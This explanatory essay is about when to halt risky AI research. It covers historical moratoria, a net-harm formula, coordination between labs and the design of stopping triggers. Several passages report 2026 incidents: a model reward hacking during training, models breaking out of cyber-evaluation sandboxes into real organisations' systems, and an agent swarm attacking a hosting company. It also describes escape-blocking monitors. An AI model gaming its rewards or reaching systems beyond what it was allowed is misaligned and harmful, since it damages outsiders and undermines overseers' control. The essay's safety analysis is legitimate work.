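# When to halt risky AI research: judging net harm, setting triggers, and obeying legitimate government instructions

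## What a halting condition is and where the idea comes from

A halting condition is a statement, made in advance, of what will cause an organisation to stop a piece of work, who decides, and what must be true before the work restarts. In the 1940s the judges at Nuremberg set out a simple one for medical experiments, and in 1974 a group of molecular biologists asked their colleagues to observe one. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now write them too, for work that might help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks, or might produce a system its makers cannot control.

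Writing the condition early helps because it is hard to decide well once the danger has arrived. By then the organisation has spent the money and perhaps announced the product, and a rival may be weeks behind, so managers are tempted to interpret doubtful evidence favourably. A condition fixed beforehand does not remove this pressure, but people inside and outside the organisation can compare the decision with it. The drawback is that staff can come to treat the condition as permission to carry on without further thought until it applies.

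Here, a halt is any stop. A pause is a halt that the organisation intends to end, and a delay is a decision not to start on the planned date.

### The five parts

A halting condition has five parts: the work it covers, the trigger (the observable event or measurement that brings it into force), the decision-maker, the action, and the resumption criterion (what someone must show before the halted work may restart).

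A hypothetical company training a model called Heron might adopt the following rule. Every month, staff will test Heron on 100 expert questions about making viruses more dangerous. If it answers more than 20 correctly, the head of safety will stop all training of Heron and its variants within a day. Training will restart only after an outside assessor confirms that the company can protect the model from theft. The numbers are arbitrary, but the rule fails if any part is missing.

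If the rule doesn't specify the work it covers, the company can stop the run named Heron and move the same engineers and chips to a near-copy with another name. If the trigger is only that Heron "becomes dangerous", people debate every monthly result while training continues. Without a named decision-maker, a score of 31 can sit in a shared folder for weeks because the head of safety thinks stopping is the chief executive's call and the chief executive is waiting for a recommendation. A rule whose action is to "respond appropriately" may lead to nothing more than a memo. Without a resumption criterion, the chips stand idle at great cost until someone restarts the run three weeks later because nobody can say what the company is waiting for. Or managers who fear that a halt could last forever make sure that the next one never begins.

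### What there is to halt

Most of the public argument concerns frontier models, the models at or near the highest level of general capability reached so far. A developer builds and uses such a model in stages, and can stop at any of several points:

- A pretraining run, the first and most costly stage of training, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of data. Stopping here means that the more capable model never comes to exist.
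- Reinforcement learning (RL), later training in which the developer rewards the model for succeeding at tasks. A company can halt RL and still keep, and use, the pretrained model.
- Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, including its use to build the next model. Outsiders rarely see this, and a halt on sales leaves it untouched.
- An evaluation, meaning a test of what a model can do or tends to do. A test of hacking skill may put real tools in the model's reach, so the test itself can cause damage.
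- Publication of methods, of results, or of the trained model's files. There is an old precedent: TIME's *Doomsday* recalls that in 1939 a handful of physicists asked their colleagues to stop publishing atomic data.
- A release to customers or the public.
- A whole programme, with everything above in it.

Halting AI work at one stage doesn't halt it at the others. A company that cancels a model's release may truthfully announce that it has stopped, while its engineers still use the model every day to write code for its successor.

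### Two grounds for stopping

An organisation may conclude for itself that continuing its work would do more harm than good. It reaches this conclusion by applying a net-harm test, which compares the expected harm and benefit of continuing with those of stopping. The expected harm and benefit of stopping depend on the counterfactual, which is what would happen if this organisation stopped, including what its rivals would do.

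The other ground for halting is an instruction to stop from a political body that has the right to give it and has followed an acceptable process. A legitimate instruction applies whether or not the organisation agrees about the harm. A laboratory that obeys only the orders it would have given itself is, in effect, still relying on the first ground alone.

The people who build a model see the test results first and probably understand them best, but they also stand to profit from continuing. A government usually learns later and learns less, but it can also stop rivals and, at least in a democracy, answers to the people who would bear the harm and have no say in the company. A halting condition therefore uses both the organisation's own judgement, in case the government is slow or has no law that fits, and government instructions, in case the organisation has talked itself into continuing.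 An order can serve a minister's grudge as easily as public safety, so the promise must be to obey only legitimate instructions. There were examples of both kinds of halting condition in 2026, when AI companies paused parts of their own work and, in June, the US government issued an order.

### Medicine and biology

*The Nuremberg Code*, from the records of the war-crimes trials at Nuremberg after the Second World War, lists ten principles for experiments on human beings. The tenth requires the scientist in charge to be prepared to end the experiment at any stage if there is "probable cause to believe" that continuing is likely to injure, disable or kill the subject. This principle contains four of the five parts of a halting condition: the work, the trigger, the decision-maker and the action. It lacks a resumption criterion, which is hardly needed in a rule for ending an experiment outright.

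Under principle ten, likely injury to one subject is enough to require a halt, however many patients the results might help, so it is not a net-harm test. Risk is weighed against benefit under principle six, which requires that the degree of risk never exceed the humanitarian importance of the problem. Principle nine gives the subject, too, the power to end the experiment on reaching a state in which continuing seems impossible. AI research has no good counterpart to this, because most of the people a dangerous model would put at risk have never heard of it and cannot withdraw from the research. The nearest thing they have is a political body with the power to order a halt. This argument for the second ground holds even if the government knows less than the company.

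The biologists' moratorium grew out of one scientist's decision to hold off on an experiment. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was joining DNA from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. A colleague, Robert Pollack, warned him that tumour genes from a virus might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium common in the human gut. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg held off because he could not be certain that he and his staff were not at risk. His decision did not bind anyone else, and by the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had put genes for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*. According to TIME, some of the scientists who wrote to ask for the material were planning the kind of experiment that Berg had given up.

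In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues asked scientists throughout the world, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, to defer two types of experiment. The first would make new plasmids (small loops of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria) that might give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins they did not already have. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself in this way. The group left a wider class of experiments, which used animal DNA, to researchers' own judgement, but warned against undertaking them lightly. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the halt would delay or even end some worthwhile science. Work could restart once researchers had either evaluated the hazards better or developed adequate methods to keep the molecules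 from spreading.

This is close to a complete halting condition, but the eleven signatories gave nobody the power to rule that the criterion had been met. They called instead for an international meeting. According to the National Library of Medicine, the moratorium held everywhere despite protests from many scientists. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, with lawyers and 16 journalists present, to decide whether to lift it.

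They decided, though not unanimously, that most of the work should go ahead with safeguards, meaning technical or organisational measures that lower the chance or the size of a harm. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out the principle that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. They described four levels of containment, from laboratory coats and a ban on eating at the bench up to air locks, showers and incinerated exhaust air. Experiments stayed off limits if they used DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, used toxin genes, or grew more than ten litres of culture able to make harmful products.

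The participants restarted the research because containment had improved, which met only one half of the 1974 criterion. Above all, biologists had realised that they could build bacteria with a restricted capacity to multiply outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this into guidelines in July 1976. For one grade of experiment, researchers had to use a strain of which, on average, one bacterium in 100 million would survive in the open. The participants had not evaluated the hazards when they restarted. Berg and colleagues wrote that estimates of risk would be "difficult and intuitive at first", and that little was known about how laboratory strains survive in the outside world. The halt gave people time to develop a safeguard, and the work could restart before everyone agreed how dangerous it was.

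The Asilomar precedent carries over to AI less clearly than its frequent mention suggests. According to the National Library of Medicine, experience showed within a few years that the dangers were minimal. A critic can conclude that the moratorium protected nobody, though a defender can answer that no one could have known in 1974 how small the dangers were, and that the delay was short.

The defender has the stronger argument, mostly because the sacrifice was so small. Two circumstances kept it small. The NIH funded the vast majority of the projects and could withhold money from anyone who ignored the rules, and the technique had no practical application yet, so no company lost a product. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, are privately funded and already sell what they make. Politicians did not leave the matter entirely to the scientists. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, voted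 for its own moratorium in the same month as the guidelines.

### Machine intelligence

AI researchers had looked at the question two years before the biologists acted, and put it off. In June 1972 ten men, most of them from the field, met on Lake Como to discuss the social implications of machine intelligence. *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) shows from the archives that they listed risks that still sound current, including loss of control over systems too complex to understand and "international cut-throat competition". But they largely refused to consider limits on their own research. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, thought it "too early to speculate". Powell calls such claims disingenuous, because the same men speculated freely about the future and had funding to protect.

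Donald Michie, who had organised the meeting and had been a geneticist before he turned to machines, went further soon after the biologists called their halt in 1974. He pointed out that Britain's Medical Research Council had recently supported a six-month moratorium on some genetic engineering while experts studied the risk. He wrote that machine intelligence might at some stage raise legitimate concerns of the same character, and that in that case he "would certainly support such a 'holding operation'". A leading researcher had thus accepted that his own field might one day have to stop, but he was stating an attitude more than a halting condition, since he gave no trigger beyond "legitimate concerns" and named nobody to judge them.

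The call for an actual stop came in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. In the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter had 27,565 signatures by early May, including those of the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the laboratories could not arrange that quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The letter therefore includes both grounds for halting, with government instruction as the fallback.

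The request was poorly specified when judged against the five parts. The signatories gave no measure of "more powerful" and used the date as their trigger. Laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols during the pause, but the signatories did not expressly make the restart depend on finishing them, so the only firm condition for resuming was the passage of six months. The biologists' 1974 request was narrower and better specified.

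Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, refused to sign for a different reason. In his TIME article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, he granted that a six-month pause would be better than nothing but thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He added that the key thresholds on the way to smarter-than-human intelligence may not be obvious.

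The laboratories did not observe the pause, no government imposed one, and models more powerful than GPT-4 followed. Many developers did, however, make conditional promises. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that their shared components included conditions for halting deployment plans. The March 2025 edition also describes commitments to halt development if a worrying capability emerges before the safeguards for it are ready.

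Under these promises, work continues until a test shows something alarming, whereas the open letter would have stopped it on a set date whatever the tests showed. The companies' approach disrupts research far less when there is no danger, but it depends almost entirely on the trigger. Yudkowsky's remark about thresholds is therefore a more serious objection to the companies' policies than to the letter he declined to sign.

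## Judging whether the work does more harm than good

An organisation cannot choose a sensible trigger until it knows how much danger would justify stopping. The net-harm test provides a figure. Call the benefit of continuing B, and the loss if a disaster happens L. The organisation should continue only if

B > (risk if it continues − risk if it stops) × L

The difference in brackets is how much this organisation adds to the probability of disaster by carrying on. Dividing B by L gives the break-even point, the largest added probability that the benefit can justify.

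B and L cover everyone affected. A company may count a new medicine towards B, but not the revenue it takes from a rival whose product is just as good. L includes losses to people who never bought anything from the company.

Suppose L is 1,000 and B is 5, measured in the same unit. The break-even added risk is 0.5%. The company thinks the total risk of disaster is 2% if it continues. If it caused all of that risk, the expected harm would be 20, four times the benefit, and it would have to stop. But it believes that if it stopped, its rivals would still create a risk of 1.8%. The added risk is then only 0.2%, so the expected harm is 2, which is less than the benefit, and the work continues.

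Now suppose that if the company stopped, its rivals would no longer fear being overtaken and would spend longer on safety. The risk they create falls to 1.2%. The added risk is then 0.8% and the expected harm is 8, so the work stops. The company's model is the same in both cases, so the managers could not tell which case they are in by testing it. That depends on how people at other companies would react.

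The formula is useful even though nobody can estimate such probabilities to a tenth of a percentage point, because it shows which guess matters. In this example, the work passes only if the rivals' risk after a halt would stay above 1.5%. If a company writes down that threshold and its reasons for expecting a higher figure, outsiders can dispute those reasons.

### "Others would do it anyway"

Many defences of risky AI work depend on a number like the 1.8%. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026 that if one company does not build powerful AI, "others will do so nearly as fast". That may well be true, but it justifies less than it seems to.

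Even if others would do the same work nearly as fast, a halt by the leader probably delays the danger by some months. In *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI, Amodei says the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. The delay is valuable mainly if somebody uses it to build a safeguard.

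A company that discounts the harm of its work for what its rivals would do has to discount the benefit in the same way, because rivals would also supply much of the benefit. In the example, rivals create nine-tenths of the risk. Suppose the 5 was the whole value of the company's work, and rivals would supply nine-tenths of that too. B is then 0.5, the expected harm is still 2, and the work should stop.

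A more serious problem is that every company can use the argument at the same time. Suppose there are five equally capable companies, each bringing a benefit of 3, with L still at 1,000. The total risk with all five is again 2%. When one leaves, the others hire its engineers and serve its customers, so the risk falls only to 1.8%. Each further departure reduces the risk by more, because fewer companies remain to take over the work.

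| Companies still working | Total risk | Expected loss | Total benefit | Benefit minus loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0% | 20 | 15 | −5 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 18 | 12 | −6 |
| 3 | 1.5% | 15 | 9 | −6 |
| 2 | 1.1% | 11 | 6 | −5 |
| 1 | 0.6% | 6 | 3 | −3 |
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With all five at work, each company finds that it adds 0.2%, and it continues because the expected harm of 2 is less than its benefit of 3. None of them has made a mistake, yet the world is worse off by 5 than if none of them did the work. Their five shares add up to only 1%, and no company counts the other 1% because each takes the work of the other four as given. If one company stops alone, the result is slightly worse, and a partial halt is better than all five continuing only once four have stopped.

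Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a similar predicament among American developers in July 2026. Their leaders were coming to agree that AI development might soon need to slow down, but that no lab could risk slowing down alone. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to back an international framework that could slow development.

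If the five companies count harm to everyone, none has a reason to restart alone once all have stopped, because doing so would bring a benefit of 3 and an expected loss of 6. Commercial gain creates a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by carrying on whatever the others do, because a company that restarts keeps the profit and shares the danger with everybody else. Agreements that stop several rivals at once can therefore succeed where a lone halt fails. Errors of judgement make halting harder still, because when several companies judge separately, the most optimistic is the most likely to go ahead, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

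A company can guard against this trap by comparing the net harm of continuing its work with two alternatives, stopping alone and stopping together with every company in its position. If continuing is better than stopping alone but worse than everyone stopping, the company has a reason to carry on for now and an equally good reason to ask for a rule that would stop them all. Anthropic took roughly this position in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). It kept working and called for the industry to adopt a lawful and verifiable way of coordinating its pace as soon as possible. Outsiders can judge whether a company is sincere by what it does when someone proposes such a rule.

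### The value of waiting

Even when the work passes the net-harm test, a short pause may be better than carrying on, because the organisation may find a defect that would change its decision.

Suppose there is a one in ten chance that a training run has a hidden defect. A sound run adds no risk, while a defective one adds 2%, an expected harm of 20. The benefit is still 5. On average the added risk is 0.2%, so the run passes with an expected gain of 3. Now suppose the company can pause to inspect the run, which lowers the expected gain by 0.5. If the inspection is certain to find any defect, and the company abandons the run when it finds one, the expected gain rises to 4. If the inspection has only a 50% chance of finding a defect, the expected gain is 3.25, still better than going ahead without inspecting. If that chance is below one third, the expected gain falls below 3, and pausing is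 worse than going ahead.

The harm in this example is irreversible. If the company could instead undo all the damage at a cost of 1, even a defective run would leave it 4 ahead, so no discovery would justify abandoning the run. An inspection would cost 0.5 and save only 0.1 on average by finding the defect early. In that case, the company should go ahead without the inspection and fix faults as they appear.

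Anthropic dealt with a reversible error of this kind in February 2026, when it noticed that Mythos Preview, a model then in reinforcement learning, was reward hacking (finding ways to earn the reward without doing the task). Anthropic went back to a copy of the model from before the behaviour appeared and lost three days of training. It could do this because it still controlled the model. A company can't undo the theft of a model or an attack on someone else's computers.

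A longer pause came in April, when Anthropic froze all changes to its RL environments for about a month because staff were producing them faster than they could check them. These environments are the tasks and scoring rules on which a model practises. During the freeze, the company flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could cheat, and reinstated them only after fixing them.

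It was still not high enough. Human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, and other faulty environments went undetected. Anthropic suspects that such faults contributed to incidents it disclosed in July. In a later assessment of those incidents, Anthropic admitted that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe, meaning behaviour so far from what a model's makers intended. Anthropic might have found nothing more by pausing for longer with the same audits.

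Amodei (2026) makes the same point in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that the pause the Future of Life Institute asked for in 2023 made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their risks was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are far more instructive and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

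He is probably right that an inspection would find more now than in 2023, but a pause has other uses. Laboratories could have written the shared safety protocols that the institute's letter requested, and governments could have prepared laws, without waiting for a more capable model.

Waiting also does irreversible harm. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and if useful medical research were delayed for long, other families would lose people in the same way. The think tank IFP lists faster growth, new technologies and cures among the things a slowdown might forgo. A pause should end when another month is likely to prevent less harm than it causes, even though there is always some chance that the extra month would reveal something.

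### Whether a halt would help

People who agree that AI is dangerous can still disagree about halting it. *Pause For Thought* describes a 2023 debate in which the participants all thought AI might destroy the world, but could not agree on what a pause meant, whether one was possible, or whether it would make things better or worse.

Amodei now wants to slow AI development but not halt it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

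Amodei's case is stronger than "others would do it anyway". He thinks the risks of AI are not fixed, and that developers can make them very small by training, inspecting and restraining their models carefully. He also thinks that a careful company makes its competitors safer. He asks new recruits to tell the firms they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and reports that those firms then almost always take more interest in it. If this effect is large, Anthropic's work could even lower the total risk. Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that being ahead also accelerates the field. His stories about recruits do not show whether the safety benefit outweighs the risk added by that acceleration.

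Amodei's view of what is feasible has already shifted. In January, he called even a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian countries would keep going. He conceded only that denying them chips could give democracies a few years' lead, which they could use to be more careful. By September, he was calling for a slower pace across the industry.

Two things had changed his mind. AI was increasingly speeding up its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents (models that act over many steps without direction) had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. Both developments concern the danger of continuing, and neither makes authoritarian states more willing to stop. His estimate of the danger had risen, and he became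 more willing to attempt what he had called untenable. When people confidently claim that a halt is infeasible, their confidence may partly reflect how much they want one.

Advocates of a moratorium want to stop all work on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Hunt, a Labour peer and former British minister, supports a prohibition until there is scientific consensus that the work can proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. He stresses that a loss of control could be irreversible. A government that wins the race to build superintelligence might lose control of its own military systems, which is in no nation's interest. He points out that states reached a nuclear treaty during the Cold War, and that 98% of the world's nations have ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention.

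In the United States, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. One of the advocates' premises also has some support from the industry. The Business Times' *Beyond our control* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond our control if it were vastly beyond our understanding. If they are right, above some level of capability no amount of care will make the risk very small, and Amodei's third reason fails.

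The case for a moratorium is weakest on whether states would join. Hunt grants that the major military powers have a clear incentive to seek a decisive advantage. Each may agree that losing control would be terrible but still expect to keep control itself. Chemical weapons were easier to give up because they have little use outside war, whereas a government that renounces superintelligence may believe it is also giving up economic growth and medical advances. Hunt answers that governments can restrict the most powerful models and let beneficial applications flourish. States would then give up less by joining, but they would still have the military incentive to stay out.

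Others hold that a halt would mainly help rivals. Their best argument is that the companies most willing to stop are probably the most careful ones. Suppose a careful leader halts, a reckless rival takes its place, and the total risk rises from 2% to 2.3%. The added probability from the leader's work is then −0.3%. That work reduces the expected harm by 3, so the leader should continue even if the work brings no other benefit.

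Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, gave a reason of this kind in February 2026, when the company dropped a central safety pledge. He told TIME, as quoted by Frontier Voices, that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic later proposed a coordinated slowdown but argued, according to a summary from Fudan University, that a pause by one laboratory would accomplish much less. Amodei applies the same reasoning to countries. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports his view that no slowdown should let China overtake the United States and its allies.

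Whether China would overtake the United States during an American slowdown is uncertain. *America First*, a newsletter essay written after the July petition, suggests that Chinese developers make much of their progress by training on the output of American models. If so, they could stay close behind the Americans but might not take the lead, and a slowdown in the United States alone might slow everyone. The essay calls this speculation, offers little evidence beyond social media posts, and acknowledges that Chinese laboratories have pioneered important techniques.

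*Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* summarises the blogger Scott Alexander's estimates that the United States has about ten times China's computing power and that safety rules add at most 1–2% to the cost of training. These figures suggest that the United States can take considerable precautions without losing its lead, but they do not show that it would still be ahead after stopping for two years.

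In much of this quarrel, the two sides are discussing different proposals. In Alexander's satirical dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter keeps proposing an enforceable agreement under which America and China would both pause, and an opponent keeps replying that a unilateral pause would let China win. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, has a similar complaint about Amodei. Fear of authoritarian states is an objection to a pause that excludes China, and Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would favour one that included everybody. Mowshowitz presumes he would not. If so, Amodei's position rests on the benefits of AI and on his confidence that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz finds no argument for that confidence, or for supposing that Anthropic would notice in time if it were misplaced.

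Mowshowitz's question is worth answering for anyone in this dispute, because the answer shows which estimates they disagree about. People who would refuse even a universal pause disagree with the moratorium's advocates about how safe careful work can be, or about how much would be lost by delaying. If someone would accept a universal pause, the only disagreement is about whether other companies and countries would join and keep their word.

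If L is a million and B is still 5, the break-even added risk is 0.0005%. The benefit then hardly matters, and the decision depends almost entirely on whether a halt would raise or lower the risk. Even a very large L therefore doesn't settle whether to halt. Somebody who fears human extinction can consistently want every company to stop but not want the most careful one to stop alone.

### When safety research does the damage

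The net-harm test also applies to safety research. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, made between July and September 2026, that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. The models had been taking tests of their hacking ability, which developers run to find out what safeguards a model needs.

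Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began to review 141,006 past test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, or about one in 23,500, a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems, at three organisations in all. The models' instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left a connection open. A risk that looks negligible for a single run becomes likely to cause harm over many thousands of runs, so the weighing of harm against good should cover the whole programme of evaluations.

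The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge across seven models in July 2026. Staff had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to see the most that the models could do. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on someone being alert.

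AISI had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models. It admits that it did not revisit the judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. The benefit of internet access had stayed much the same while the added risk grew. Any organisation whose work has passed the net-harm test should repeat the test when it moves to a stronger model.

Abandoning such tests would also be dangerous, because developers would then release models without knowing what they can do. But a safer version of the test is usually possible. If a test with internet access is worth 5 and a sealed one is worth 4, internet access adds only 1, which must outweigh the added risk. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access each time instead of allowing it by default.

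Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its review, after seeing transcripts that suggested Claude might have reached the internet. It identified the three incidents the next day. Acting on a suspicion was sensible, because pausing tests for a few days did little harm and further runs could have harmed more outsiders. The halt did not cover other organisations. AISI's agents took their unsanctioned actions between 25 and 28 July, and most of those actions came from Mythos 5, one of the models in Anthropic's own incidents.

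The pause in internal evaluations was brief. Before restarting them, Anthropic moved the riskiest to stronger isolation and added a monitor that blocks escape attempts as they happen. Tests by outside partners took longer to resume but were running again by 31 August. Anthropic asked these partners to keep the internet off by default, check the isolation before every evaluation, and confirm that the model could solve the task without leaving the test. They also had to state the limits in the model's instructions and end any run in which the model broke them.

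Halting evaluations can backfire if other work continues, because the developer then knows less and less about a model that keeps improving. Anthropic reduced this danger by also pausing its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. A condition that halts evaluations should also pause any training or release that depends on their results.

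## Writing triggers that fire in time

The net-harm test defines how much danger would justify a halt, but nobody can measure that danger directly. Staff need something they can observe, such as a test score or a break-in, and a fixed point at which they must act. That point has to come well before the danger reaches the level that justifies a halt, because a model in training keeps changing while people measure it.

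The hypothetical company behind Heron will stop training it when the model correctly answers more than 20 of 100 questions about making viruses more dangerous. Suppose the company's experts think Heron could significantly help someone build a biological weapon once it answers 40. The score has never risen by more than 12 points between monthly tests, and it could rise by another 3 in the week that staff need to mark the answers. That makes a possible rise of 15 points before training stops, so any threshold above 25 might bring the halt too late. A threshold of 20 leaves five points for errors in these estimates.

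### Kinds of trigger

Heron's trigger is a level of capability. It can halt work before anyone is hurt, but someone has to think of the capability in advance. A company that tests only for knowledge of viruses will not discover that its model is good at fraud. The warning may also come late, when there is already a finished model to steal, because developers often learn what a model can do only after building it, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out.

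A company can also stop training when it finds that a safeguard is missing, for example that nobody has been monitoring what the model does on the company's own computers. Training can then resume once the safeguard is in place. But a company that doesn't look for gaps won't find any, and will keep training. It is safer to let training continue only if a named person has checked every safeguard within the past month, because training then stops if nobody does the checks.

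Incidents are the hardest triggers to explain away because something has already happened. They also fire the latest, so they are useless as the only protection against irreversible harm. They work better if near misses and suspicions count too. In July, for example, Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on the basis of a suspicion alone. However, staff may hesitate to report a near miss if they know the report will stop their colleagues' work.

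Sometimes the measurement fails. If Heron answers 98 of the 100 questions correctly, the test can no longer show whether Heron is still improving. Losing the ability to measure should be a separate trigger, because without measurements nobody knows whether the capability trigger should have fired. This trigger also needs a threshold, because all measurement is imperfect and any flaw would otherwise halt the research.

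Events elsewhere can also be triggers, such as a theft from a rival, a newly published method or another laboratory's accident. If the UK's AI Security Institute had suspended its tests with internet access whenever another laboratory's agents escaped, OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack would have stopped those tests days before the institute's own agents misbehaved. Such rules are easy to write, but following them can be disruptive because they give outsiders some control over an organisation's timetable. A rival might even exaggerate an accident to trigger a halt.

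Nobody has to detect a problem to trigger a fixed waiting period. Work stops on a set date or when a stage is complete, and stays stopped for a set time. The drawbacks are that the rule delays harmless models as well as dangerous ones, and that the period ends whether or not anyone has learned anything from it.

### Rewriting "pause when necessary"

Real commitments are often vague. Amodei promised to stop if Anthropic no longer believed that AI can be built safely, but nobody outside the company could test that. Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), no incident prompted the delay, and staff used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. The company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with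 its progress by January. Anthropic was right to act before an accident, but outsiders cannot tell how much progress would satisfy it.

Suppose Heron's makers have promised to "pause when necessary". To make this testable, they must say which observations make a pause necessary and what happens if the observations are missing or unclear. They might write that the head of safety will stop all training of Heron and its variants within a day if:

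- Heron answers more than 20 of 100 fresh questions correctly in the monthly virus test;
- the result of a monthly test is more than seven days late, or examiners still disagree about it after seven days;
- examiners find signs in more than five answers that Heron recognised the test;
- nobody has confirmed within the past month that the monitor on Heron's activity works;
- Heron reaches any computer outside its test network without permission, or staff have reason to suspect that it has.

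The numbers are again arbitrary, but an outsider with access to the records could check every line. The seven-day limit is there to keep an AI company from training indefinitely while it waits for certainty. The same problem affects a test that the statistician Abraham Wald described in 1945, which keeps collecting data until the result is clear one way or the other. Factories had used it to check wartime production, but *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* mentions a possible reason that medicine never widely adopted it: the test may never end if the truth lies between the two answers.

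An exact list of triggers will leave out some dangers. Tyson, Pedroza and colleagues (2016) complain in *Stopping guidelines for an effectiveness trial* that the rules for stopping clinical trials are often vague, but accept that no definitive rule can cover all circumstances. The FEAST trial, which tested a way of giving fluids to severely ill African children, stopped early even though its monitoring committee had no explicit stopping rule. According to *When enough is enough*, the protocol required only "proof beyond reasonable doubt" that one treatment was better.

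But that committee was independent of the investigators, whereas an AI company usually interprets its own vague promise. The company can keep some discretion if it can only be used to stop research. The head of safety may stop Heron for reasons not on the list, but may not let it continue when something on the list has happened.

### False alarms and missed alarms

Chance alone can make a trigger halt training when there is no danger (a false alarm) or fail to halt it when there is (a missed alarm). Suppose Heron could answer 15% of all possible questions of this kind, a level the company considers harmless. On a given set of 100, it would get more than 20 right about 7% of the time, which would halt training. If it could answer 25%, which is over the threshold, it would get 20 or fewer right about 15% of the time, and training would continue.

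Repeating the test makes false alarms more likely and missed alarms less likely. If Heron's ability stays at 15%, the company has a 56% chance of at least one false alarm in twelve monthly tests. If its ability is 25%, there is only a 2% chance that two tests in a row will miss it, though even one missed test means another month of training.

A bigger test reduces both errors. With 400 questions and the same 20% threshold, the company would wrongly stop the weaker Heron less than 1% of the time and miss the stronger one about 1% of the time. If 400 questions are too many to run every month, the company can use the small test to decide when to stop and the large one to decide whether to restart, so that a false alarm delays the work by a few days.

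Medical statisticians have studied repeated testing for decades, because researchers want to end a trial early if one treatment is clearly better. They usually test at the 5% level, which means they call a difference significant if one at least as large would occur no more than 5% of the time when the treatments are equally good. A single look at the data therefore has a 5% false-alarm rate. With five looks, each at the 5% level, the rate rises to about 14%. This is lower than the 23% for five separate trials because each look includes the patients from earlier looks.

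In *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (2023), Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner simulated a trial of two equally good treatments. About two-fifths of the way through, with 143 patients in each group, 45 had done well in one group and 29 in the other. The difference was significant at the 5% level, and careless researchers would have stopped the trial there. By the end, the gap was still 16 patients, but the groups were so much larger that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large 21% of the time.

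The remedy is to require stronger evidence at each look, so the false-alarm rate for the whole trial stays at about 5%. The table gives the level a result must reach at each of five equally spaced looks under three well-known sets of boundaries.

| Look | No correction | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming | Peto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.6% | 0.0005% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 5% | 1.6% | 0.13% | 0.1% |
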